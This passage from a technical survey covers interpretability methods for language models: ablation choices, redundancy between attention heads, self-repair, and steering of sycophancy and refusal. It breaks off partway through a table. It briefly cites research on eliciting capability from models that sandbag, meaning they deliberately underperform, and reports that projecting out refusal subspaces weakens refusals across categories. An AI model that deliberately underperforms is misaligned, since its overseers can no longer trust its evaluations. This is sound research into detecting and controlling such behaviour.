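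The study measures effects by KL divergence, which compares the model's output probabilities before and after ablation. Even for independent heads, the divergence from ablating two together need not equal the sum of their separate divergences. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so two heads with identical small effects have a joint divergence of about twice the sum, even if neither backs up the other. Logit differences are easier to interpret in this test.

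Another problem is that ablating a very large group of heads damages the model too broadly to identify the backups. Wang found that ablating a model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from repeated text, depending on the model. To account for the rest of the gain, he ablated a much larger group of heads with strongly coupled weights. In Pythia-2.8B, this group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. But ablating a control group from the same layers, which overlapped only partly with the first group, also removed 90.5% of the gain.

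### What to put in place of a head's output

The result also depends on what the researcher replaces the head's output with. Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation keeps any constant part of the output, and the effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt the researcher draws.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree about which head matters. In one layer of the model in *Gotta Catch them all*, zeroing head 1 has the largest effect, but the paper describes it as a head whose average output can substitute for its contribution, so mean ablation would presumably rank it much lower. Heads 10 and 11 have smaller effects when zeroed but carry the strongest signal specific to sycophancy.

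Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false version and record a component's activation on both. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ the partner's activation minus the original. Replacing the original activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

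A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the pair, and −1 replaces the activation with the other statement's value. Suppose the activation is 10 on the true statement and 8 on the false one. Replacing either activation with the mean of 9 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −9 on the true statement and +9 on the false one.

Zeroing therefore doesn't erase the signal in this example. The activation is lower for false statements, so zero resembles an extremely false statement on either prompt. The effect of resampling depends on the donor value. On the true statement, a donor value of 8 reverses the signal and a donor value of 10 changes nothing.

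A positive interaction is more convincing if it appears under both mean and resample ablation. When resampling two heads, it is best to take both outputs from the same donor prompt, because outputs from different prompts might conflict in ways that wouldn't occur in a normal run.

### Testing every subset

With more than two heads, researchers can keep each possible subset in turn and ablate the rest. The four heads A, B, C and D have 16 subsets, and on prompt p1, C and D each have an entry of 1. If the right answer needs a total of at least 3, the model succeeds with the 12 subsets that contain A or B. If it needs at least 9, the model succeeds only with the four subsets that contain both A and B.

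The Shapley value summarises such results with one number per head. Imagine starting with all $n$ heads ablated and restoring them one at a time. A head's Shapley value is the average improvement when the researcher restores it, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_h=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_h^{\pi}\cup\{h\})-v(P_h^{\pi})\big].$$

Here $v$ is the model's performance with a given set of heads, and $P_h^{\pi}$ is the set restored before $h$ in order $\pi$.

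The whole improvement comes from whichever of A and B is restored first when the answer needs a total of 3, and from whichever is restored second when it needs 9. Each is restored first half the time, so A and B both have a Shapley value of 1/2 in both cases, while C and D have 0. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish heads that can replace each other from heads that only work together. Telling them apart requires the subset results or the interactions.

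Ten heads have 1,024 subsets and 20 have more than a million, so for larger groups researchers usually sample random orders or use an approximation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) adds half of each pairwise interaction to a head's individual value, which is exact if no interactions involve three or more heads. It uses the resulting values to choose which heads to prune, but calculates them from the entropy of the heads' attention choices instead of from ablation losses. A low value therefore doesn't directly show that the model can do without the head.

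*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calculates Shapley values for a classifier rather than for the language model itself. The classifier uses measurements of the model's heads to predict whether its answer is correct. A head can be informative for the classifier even if removing it from the model would hardly affect the answer.

### Early pruning results

The idea that many heads are redundant goes back to two 2019 studies, which predate today's large models. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues zeroed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed little on the tasks they tested. Michel's group also removed large groups of heads without much loss, and often one head per layer was enough.

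Voita and colleagues gave each head a learnable mask and trained the model with a penalty for keeping heads. They found specialised heads that attended to particular positions, followed syntax or picked out rare words, and concluded that many of the other heads could be removed.

Good performance after pruning doesn't show that the remaining heads could have replaced the removed ones beforehand. The removed heads may have done nothing for the task, and training during pruning can teach the remaining heads new functions.

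### Backup heads in GPT-2

The IOI task in GPT-2 small provides a clearer case of replacement. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three main name-mover heads and eight backup name movers that contribute more when the main ones are missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how well the backups compensate in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Removing the three main heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

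To check that the backups' increased output was responsible, they removed the main heads but froze the backups at their original outputs. The preference fell by a further 0.57 logits.

Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues measured every other head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main name movers removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the documented backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the model is damaged.

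The method transfers less clearly to other mechanisms. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads whose effects grew more also tended to account for more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

The same comparison could help explain why averaging out the shared sycophancy heads in two large Llama models had no clear effect. If backup heads were compensating, they should become more important after the ablation. If no other heads did, the models may not need the shared heads for sycophancy.

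In an older, informal example, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* gave Llama-3-8B pairs of numbers following the rule $y=2x+3$. Ablating every head in layers 10 and 11 barely changed the answer, but heads in layer 13 became strongly active. This suggests that the layer 13 heads act as a backup, though heads can become more active without replacing the function of the ablated ones.

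### Self-repair and normalisation

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of the model make up for a missing component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it on general text in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. They calculated a head's direct effect (DE), which is how much its write raises the logit of the correct next token without passing through later layers. Then they resample-ablated the head and calculated

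$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head. An average repair of 60% therefore wouldn't mean that the model restores 60% of the effect on each prompt.

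Surprisingly, even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later attention or MLP layer could compensate for them. The final normalisation step explains how this is possible. It divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, and removing a head often makes the stream shorter. Dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ is the factor before ablation and $S'$ the factor afterwards, then for a last-layer head

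$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. This is less than half of the direct effect removed, even though no other component changes its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The amount of self-repair can depend on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

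Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output. When the head is missing, they have less to cancel, so their outputs change in a way that offsets the loss.

The 30% figure may not apply to other tasks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false task to normalisation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed in GPT-2, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

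### Dormant backups or constant opposition

Self-repair sounds like a reaction to damage, but it may largely reflect opposition that is already present. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four instruction-tuned models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, they found one or two MLP neurons that carry about half of the signal for whether a statement is true. They varied the dose $\lambda$ on these neurons and measured how much later directions contributed to the right verdict. Over the normal range, a later direction $r$ approximately followed a straight line:

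$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction contributes more as the main signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. Of the 81 directions they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 strengthened the main signal. On the IOI task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

If a backup switched on only after a failure, its response would stay flat and then rise suddenly. The lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses reasonably well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, so a sudden switch is unlikely. But the researchers chose directions that write recognisable words for truth or falsehood, and the main experiments cover one task at one token position, so they don't establish that all self-repair works this way.

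The findings on backup name movers are compatible with this account. These heads already contribute to the right name in the intact model, and their contribution grows gradually as Gong and colleagues remove more of the main heads. A negative slope describes this growth whether the head initially opposes or supports the answer.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers evidence that more than one process is involved. It removes ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time. The net contribution of the backups rises, while copy suppression, in which heads lower the score of a token the model is about to copy, falls almost to zero.

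The study then removes the retrieval heads' writes only from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads increase their direct contribution, but the backup heads hardly respond. The copy-suppression heads therefore seem to react directly to the missing writes, while the backup heads seem to respond through a less direct route.

### Keeping one head from each cluster

If similar heads are redundant, we should be able to group them and keep one from each group. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) tried this on BERT in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*. They described each head by how its attention maps differ between classes of text, clustered the heads, and kept the one in each cluster with the largest estimated effect on the loss. They then fine-tuned the smaller model for three epochs. The table gives accuracy on a five-class sentiment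 task for the larger BERT model, which has 384 heads.

| Heads kept | One per cluster | Joint DSP (learns weights and mask together) | AttAttr (ranks heads, no fine-tuning afterwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.0% | 55.5% | 54.6% | 51.1% |
| 15.3% | 53.3% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

The full model scored 56.8%, so keeping fewer than a sixth of the heads lowered the score by only 3.5 percentage points. AttAttr scored much lower, but the comparison is partly unfair because that method gave the model no chance to recover after pruning. Joint DSP is a better comparison, and it scored slightly higher on one test of textual inference (84.5% against 84.0%).

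The two methods also kept quite different heads. In one run on the smaller BERT model, which has 144 heads, each method kept 69, and 36 of these were the same. Two random selections would share about 33 on average (69²/144). Under heavier pruning, each kept 26 and they shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Apparently, many different sets of heads can support similar accuracy after training.

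This makes it hard to attribute the result to the clusters. Livertovsky and colleagues don't include randomly chosen heads among their baselines, and a remaining head can learn a new function during fine-tuning. A more direct test would skip fine-tuning and compare the damage from removing every head in one cluster with the damage from removing the same number of heads from different clusters. If heads within a cluster can replace one another, removing the whole cluster should do more damage.

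### One attention behaviour across several heads

Clustering heads by attention assumes that heads with similar attention do the same work. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*) found cases where a single attention behaviour spans several heads that seem to move different information.

They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that can extend across all the heads in a layer, instead of starting with heads. SVD also produces rank-one pieces, but this method can use more pieces than the matrix's rank, and the pieces don't have to be perpendicular. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few on any input and keeps working when they remove any combination of the others, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

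Head 1.1 places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads in its layer also attend to recent tokens. One query piece and one key piece account for much of this behaviour. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Head 1.4 can attend many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend only a few tokens back.

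To see whether the heads move the same information, Bushnaq and colleagues compared their OV matrices. A plain comparison can mislead, because two heads might share a strong reading direction along which real activations hardly vary. They therefore used PCA to find the directions in which the layer's inputs vary (the columns of $Z$) and the amount of variation along each (the diagonal matrix $D$), and weighted each head's OV matrix accordingly:

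$$\widetilde W_h=W_{OV}^hZD.$$

From this they computed $M_h^{\text{read}}=\widetilde W_h^{\top}\widetilde W_h$ and $M_h^{\text{write}}=\widetilde W_h\widetilde W_h^{\top}$. For each kind of matrix, the data-weighted OV similarity of heads $a$ and $b$ is

$$S(M_a,M_b)=\frac{\langle M_a,M_b\rangle_F}{\lVert M_a\rVert_F\,\lVert M_b\rVert_F},$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A value of 1 means that the heads read or write in the same directions with the same relative strengths, and 0 means that the directions don't overlap.

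Suppose two heads both read direction 1 with a strength of 10, and each also reads a direction of its own with a strength of 1. Without weighting, their reading similarity is almost exactly 1. If the inputs vary 100 times less along direction 1 than along the other two, the weighted similarity is about 0.0001, because the shared direction carries almost none of the information the heads receive.

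Without weighting, the expected similarity between random heads of this size is about 0.14. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their weighted values with those for weighted random matrices. For attention to the previous token, the heads' reading directions overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their writing directions overlapped about as much or slightly more. The heads that attend to text boundaries also read fairly different directions, but their writing directions overlapped somewhat more than random ones.

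The heads therefore seem to share what determines where they attend but mostly carry different information forward, so deleting all but one would probably lose what the others carry. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the patterns as weak, and comparing weights doesn't test whether one head can replace another. The model is also tiny by current standards. A useful test would be to ablate these heads separately and together and measure which information disappears.

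### Matching the ablation to the similarity

The table shows what each measure suggests about redundancy and how to test it. Heads found to be redundant on one set of prompts may not be redundant on another.

| Measure | What a high value suggests | Ablation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between effects | The heads matter on the same prompts, whether as substitutes or as partners | Ablate each head alone and then both; substitutes should give a joint loss well above the sum |
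| Similar attention maps | The heads attend to the same tokens but may carry different information | Mean-ablate each head and then both, and measure the information that each might carry |
| High $R^2$ when predicting one head's vectors from another's | The second head contains most of the information in the first | Replace the first head's vectors with the predictions on new text, as in the key-value cache test, and compare the loss with mean ablation |
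| High CCA or CKA between outputs | The outputs contain similar information (CCA) or vary in similar ways (CKA) | Resample both outputs from the same donor prompt and compare the loss with the two single losses |
| High projection kernel between two OV matrices' write directions | The heads can write to many of the same directions | Remove the shared directions from one head's output, then from both |
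| High data-weighted OV similarity | The heads would move similar information if they attended to the same tokens | Ablate each head and then both on prompts where they do attend to the same tokens |
| High Jaccard overlap between two tasks | The tasks use many of the same heads, which says little about whether those heads can replace one another | Ablate the shared heads singly and together, and measure both tasks |

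## Choosing which heads and directions to change

If several heads supply the same signal, changing one of them may have little effect. Researchers then have to change the whole group, or the residual stream after all of them have written to it. Redundancy tests therefore help them decide where to intervene.

Researchers also have to decide what to change (a head's whole output, one direction or a subspace) and by how much. The measures in earlier sections help them choose the heads and what to change in them. To choose the strength, they have to try several values on validation data, a set of prompts that they don't use to compute the intervention or to run the final test.

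### Adding, scaling and projecting out

Let $h$ be the activation to change, which can be a head's output or the residual stream at one layer. Let $v$ be a steering vector, and let the columns of $B$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace. The matrix $\Pi=BB^{\top}$ then picks out the part of $h$ inside that subspace. The three basic operations are

$$\text{add: } h'=h+\alpha v,\qquad \text{scale: } h'=h+(c-1)\,\Pi h,\qquad \text{project out: } h'=h-\Pi h.$$

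Projecting out a subspace is the same as scaling it with $c=0$. If the subspace covers every dimension of a head's output, scaling multiplies the whole output by $c$, so setting $c=0$ is zero ablation.

The operations affect the differences between prompts in different ways. Suppose two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4), so the first coordinate separates them, and the researcher changes only that coordinate.

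| Operation | (3, 4) becomes | (−1, 4) becomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 4) | 4 |
| Scale by 2 | (6, 4) | (−2, 4) | 8 |
| Project out | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 |

Adding a vector shifts the model's activations the same way on every prompt, so it suits a behaviour that should become more or less common overall. Scaling a direction strengthens or weakens a distinction the model already makes, and projecting the direction out erases that distinction. Researchers can scale a head's singular directions in the same way.

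Scaling and projecting out both use zero as the baseline, which may be far from any normal activation. As with ablation, it is often better to subtract an average activation first and add it back afterwards.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering software that can restrict a change to particular tokens, positions or stages of generation.

### Ranking heads

One way to choose heads is to train a probe on each head's output and keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues used this rule in 2023 for inference-time intervention (ITI), a method for making LLaMA models more truthful.

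A probe measures how easily one can read a property from a head's output, which is different from how strongly the head writes it. Suppose head A's output shifts by 0.1 between toxic and harmless text, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while head B's shifts by 5, with a standard deviation of 5. A probe on head A would be almost perfect, while a probe on head B would be right only about 69% of the time, even though head B's shift is 50 times as large.

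*Locus* (Tallini, Basile et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many heads had high probe accuracy, but only a few wrote strongly in directions related to the task. Steering with ITI increased toxicity in two of the three models, from 0.241 to 0.332 in deepseek-7b and from 0.132 to 0.145 in Llama-8B. The selection rule may not be the only reason, because ITI also used a different range of steering strengths from the other methods.

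A second rule ranks heads by how much their average output differs between two kinds of prompt. Pandey used it to find heads for sycophancy. The rule is quick to compute but tends to rank heads with large output vectors highly. Izawa and colleagues' 2026 method, style modulation heads, first selects the most influential layer and then the heads in that layer that best align with a steering vector. Restricting the change to one layer limits side effects but misses relevant heads in other layers. In Tallini and colleagues' tests, this method usually changed behaviour less than the alternatives.

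Researchers can also rank heads by how much they help a classifier predict whether the model's answer is correct. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried this on StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They sorted each head's attention maps into clusters and trained a classifier to predict from the clusters whether the model would complete Java code correctly. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time for most tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. They then zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier's predictions.

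Each test used 1,000 completions that the model originally got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. The largest improvement came when the 15-billion-parameter model predicted the end of a line. Zeroing a few heads there gave a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6% of the 2,000. For text inside quotation marks, the best gain was 112.

Zeroing enough of these heads made every originally correct completion wrong without fixing any others. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this took zeroing 100 to 400 heads in these two tasks. Zeroing random heads caused a more gradual decline, so the classifier seems to identify heads that matter.

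However, its scores are a poor guide to whether removing a head will help. Accuracy rose when Katzy and colleagues zeroed a few heads associated with wrong completions, but it also rose when they zeroed a few associated with right ones. The 13.6% gain also depends on half of the completions being wrong before the intervention. Suppose the intervention fixed 300 of 1,000 wrong completions and broke 29 of 1,000 right ones. On 2,000 completions from a model that is normally right 90% of the time, the same rates would fix 60 and break 52, a net gain of only 8.

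Changes in how heads vary together can also guide the choice of heads. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that ablating heads selected by changes in a network of SVCCA similarities worked better than ablating matched random heads.

All these rules take less compute than patching every head in turn, which is how Sun and colleagues found the heads through which persuasion works. A sensible compromise is to shortlist heads with one of the rules and then patch only those.

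### LocUS: selecting heads by the words they write

Tallini and colleagues' method, LocUS, ranks heads by explained variance, on the assumption that a head involved in sentiment, for example, will write in the directions of words such as "terrible" and "wonderful".

The researchers first built a list of about 140 words whose frequencies differ most between texts with and without the property. For some toxicity experiments, they also removed overly general words by hand. The unembedding matrix supplies a residual-stream vector for each word.

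For each head, they record its writes on a set of examples and apply the model's final normalisation. An algorithm then picks up to 50 of the word vectors that together best rebuild the head's writes, using the same 50 for every example. The head's score is

$$e_h=1-\frac{\lVert Y_h-U_hC_h\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y_h\rVert_F^2},$$

where $Y_h$ holds the writes, $U_h$ the chosen word vectors and $C_h$ the amount of each vector in each write. LocUS keeps every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for the whole model. This selected 32 to 49 heads per task in the three smaller models, or 3% to 5% of the total.

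The scores are low in absolute terms. For film reviews in deepseek-7b, the top head scored 0.111, so the word vectors rebuilt about 11% of its output. That is still well above the roughly 1% that 50 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would capture.

The words chosen for that head were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", which describe the topic rather than the sentiment. The formula doesn't subtract the head's average output, so a head that adds the same film-related vector to every review can score well. The two-standard-deviation rule will usually select some heads even if none affects the behaviour.

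### Restricting the vector and setting its strength

For each selected head, LocUS computes a difference-of-means vector $s_h$ from the head's average outputs on examples with and without the property. This vector reflects every difference between the two sets of examples, including unwanted ones such as length or topic.

To remove some of these unwanted differences, LocUS projects $s_h$ onto a subspace based on the listed words. It maps the word vectors back through $W_O$ into the head's own coordinates and picks 20 of the resulting directions to span the subspace. This keeps 16% of each head's 128 dimensions.

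Tallini and colleagues chose 20 word directions because about that many rebuild a quarter of the average head's output. A random 20-dimensional subspace would capture about 16% on average, so for a typical head the word directions are only moderately better than random ones.

They then scale the vectors so that the total size of the change is comparable to that of ordinary difference-of-means steering, which adds one vector $s_\ell$ to the residual stream at every layer. If $S$ is the set of selected heads and $s'_h$ is the restricted vector, the multiplier is

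$$\kappa=\alpha\,\frac{\sum_\ell\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{h\in S}\lVert W_O^{h}s'_h\rVert}.$$

They try ten values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 4 on validation data. A value is acceptable if accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stays at or above 99% of its original level and perplexity no more than doubles. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles. Among the acceptable values, they choose the one that reduces the behaviour most.

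Concentrating the change in a few heads requires very large vectors. For sycophancy in deepseek-7b, LocUS changed 33 of 960 heads, each by $\kappa = 95.7$ times the restricted difference between its average outputs on sycophantic and neutral responses.

### What selecting heads and restricting the vector each contribute

The table gives results for sycophancy under system prompts designed to elicit it. A language model scored each response from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more sycophantic responses. Perplexity is in brackets.

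| Intervention | Mistral-7B | deepseek-7b | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 (7.2) | 57.0 (10.7) | 80.9 (9.4) |
| Difference of means at every layer | 61.5 (7.4) | 41.5 (11.4) | 82.5 (9.5) |
| ITI | 58.5 (7.6) | 37.4 (11.4) | 82.1 (9.8) |
| Selected heads, unrestricted vector | 59.3 (8.3) | 31.5 (12.7) | 82.2 (11.0) |
| All heads, restricted vector | 58.6 (7.4) | 47.3 (11.2) | 82.1 (9.5) |
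| Selected heads, restricted vector (full LocUS) | 52.0 (8.7) | 14.9 (20.4) | 83.8 (11.4) |

In deepseek-7b, LocUS reduced sycophancy far more than any other method, but it nearly doubled perplexity, to just below the limit of 21.4. MMLU accuracy fell only from 0.514 to 0.513, but MMLU requires choosing one of four options, so a model can keep its score while its longer answers get worse. The language model that judged the answers may also have given some of them low sycophancy scores just because they were less coherent.

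Selecting heads without restricting the vector lowered the score to 31.5. Restricting the vector without selecting heads worked less well than ordinary steering. The restriction therefore helped only when combined with head selection, at least in this model. However, $\alpha$ was 2 for selected heads with an unrestricted vector and 3.5 for full LocUS, so part of the difference between those two may come from stronger steering.

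The full method's advantage is less consistent across all three tasks, which also included reducing toxicity and making film reviews less positive. LocUS beat ordinary steering in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, but selecting heads without restricting the vector beat full LocUS in four of the nine. Tallini and colleagues discuss only one of these four. The restriction preserved MMLU accuracy slightly better in six of the nine combinations but increased perplexity in seven. Selecting heads seems to be more reliable than restricting the vector.

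In Llama-8B, sycophancy rose slightly under LocUS, and no variant, at any strength, changed the validation score by more than about two points. One possible reason is that the approach relies on differences in word choice, and a model that wrongly agrees with a user may use almost the same words as one that rightly agrees.

The larger, 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shows a similar trade-off. LocUS lowered sycophancy from 75.8 to 54.4 but raised perplexity from 5.8 to 9.4. Ordinary steering lowered sycophancy to 58.2, about four fifths of that reduction, and raised perplexity only to 6.0, so it would be the better choice for many purposes.

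### PCA-guided scaling

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) scale a subspace of the residual stream instead of adding a vector to selected heads. They wanted a single control that steadily raises or lowers a model's sycophancy.

They built 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. In both prompts, the user states a preference for an answer that the model would not choose on its own, and the text ends with "Answer: (A)". In one prompt, option A is the user's answer, and in the other it is the model's own. The final tokens are identical, so the difference between the activations shouldn't come from the answer letter. (The model's own answer counts as "honest" even if it is factually wrong.)

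They subtracted the honest activation from the sycophantic one in each pair and ran PCA on the differences. Let $\mu$ be the average difference and $\Pi$ the projection onto the leading components. The change is

$$\tilde h=\mu+\beta^2\,\Pi(h-\mu)+\beta\,(I-\Pi)(h-\mu).$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 leaves the model unchanged. At $\beta=1.5$, the part inside the subspace grows by a factor of 2.25 and the rest, called the residual, by a factor of 1.5. In the experiments, raising $\beta$ generally made the models less sycophantic and lowering it made them more so.

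It isn't obvious why scaling should have this effect, because it enlarges a component whichever way it points. Chen and colleagues say that the method changes the size of the component and does not push the activation towards either behaviour. But multiplying out their formula gives

$$\tilde h=\beta^2\,\Pi h+\beta\,(I-\Pi)h-(\beta^2-1)\,\Pi\mu-(\beta-1)(I-\Pi)\mu.$$

When $\beta$ is above 1, the last two terms subtract the average sycophantic-minus-honest difference, which is ordinary steering away from sycophancy. When $\beta$ is below 1, they add it. These terms may produce part of the effect. The choice of subspace probably contributes too, since Chen and colleagues picked the layer and number of components for which honest activations most reliably had a larger share of their squared length inside the subspace than sycophantic ones.

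### What the components encode and why the residual matters

Chen and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to list the tokens at each end of the top ten components. The tokens at one end were mostly analytical words, such as "reasoning", "formally" and "false". Those at the other end were a mix of agreement words, such as "indeed" and "sure", and fragments of code with no clear connection to sycophancy.

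After centring, 200 pairs can span at most 199 directions, and the method keeps 100 of them for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and 150 for Gemma-2-9B. Many of the later components are probably noise that reflects accidental differences between particular questions.

The next table shows why the residual is necessary. It gives the largest change in sycophancy at any strength, in percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the strength and the rate of honest answers, where 1 means honesty always rises with strength.

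| Method | Largest fall in sycophancy | Largest rise in sycophancy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-guided scaling | 15.4 | 14.5 | +0.92 |
| Adding a difference-of-means vector | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 13.4 | 5.0 | +0.46 |
| Scaling with only the PCA part | 35.8 | 16.6 | −0.21 |
| Scaling with only the residual | 13.4 | 5.8 | +0.18 |

The version without the residual appears to have reduced sycophancy most, but at high strengths it often made the models give neither the honest nor the sycophantic answer. Someone who measured only sycophancy could have mistaken this breakdown for success. The version with only the residual avoided this problem but was worse at increasing sycophancy.

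Chen and colleagues suggest that the residual compensates for noise in the components. Another, simpler explanation is that the residual holds most of the model's information about the prompt, since it covers 3,996 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Removing it would probably damage the answers even if the components encoded sycophancy perfectly.

Putting examples in the prompt reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full method did, so the full method's main advantage is that its effect is predictable. But that predictability depends on the exponents. Changing them from 2 and 1 to nearby values lowered the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.48, so a new model or behaviour may need new exponents.

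The method also worked on questions without answer options, where the correlation averaged 0.94 over six combinations of model and dataset. However, each test had only 30 examples.

### Using overlap to predict side effects

A steering vector for one behaviour can change others, and testing every possible side effect would take too long. Comparing the subspaces associated with different behaviours is one way to decide what to test. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five categories of request that a model might refuse, including copyright violations, sexual content and deception.

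For each request, they wrote one prompt that told the model to comply and another that told it to follow safety rules strictly. They ran PCA on the differences between the two prompts' activations and kept two components per category. Before measuring overlap, they removed the two directions most related to the general choice between refusing and complying. Otherwise the categories would look similar just because they all involve refusal.

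Their measure of overlap is the projection kernel divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones.

They then projected out one category's subspace and measured the change in the log of the probability ratio between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY". A change of 4 multiplies or divides that ratio by about 55. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers, except in the final column.

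| Model | Effect on the same category | Average effect on the others | Average overlap | Correlation between overlap and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The side effects were almost as large as the intended effects. Projecting out random two-dimensional subspaces had effects at least 147 times smaller than the intended ones. However, Sharma and colleagues measured overlap after removing the general refusal directions, while the subspaces they projected out still contained those directions, so much of the side effect may come from weakening refusal in general.

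This could also help explain why overlap only weakly predicts the size of the effects. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation, and one of 0.16 for less than 3%. Among three larger models, the correlation was 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, but Mistral-Small-24B did not follow this pattern. Overlap is more useful for deciding which side effects to test than for estimating how large they will be.

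Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't capture the asymmetry that side effects often have. In Gemma-2-9B, projecting out the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual and harmful requests, but the reverse effects were small. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a category has larger side effects when its subspace lies closer to the general refusal directions. The evidence is mixed, because they report the opposite relationship in several cases in their appendix on larger models.

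The number of directions removed also affects how selective the change is. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, projecting out a single direction had an average effect of 2.1 on the intended category and 1.2 on the others. With two directions, the effects were 4.3 and 3.8. A third direction increased the effect on the others to 5.1 without increasing the intended effect. It therefore makes sense to start with one direction and add more only if the intended effect is too small.

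### Steering different kinds of sycophancy separately

Related behaviours don't always change together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. It used only arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly without a user's claim, and varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently.

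Difference-of-means vectors were computed at every layer for false agreement, true agreement and praise. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two agreement vectors were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The praise vector was almost perpendicular to both throughout. It would therefore be hard to reduce false agreement by steering an early layer without also reducing true agreement.

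The next table shows the effect of adding or subtracting each vector. The first number is the change in the steered behaviour, and the second is the largest change in either of the other behaviours. Both are in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
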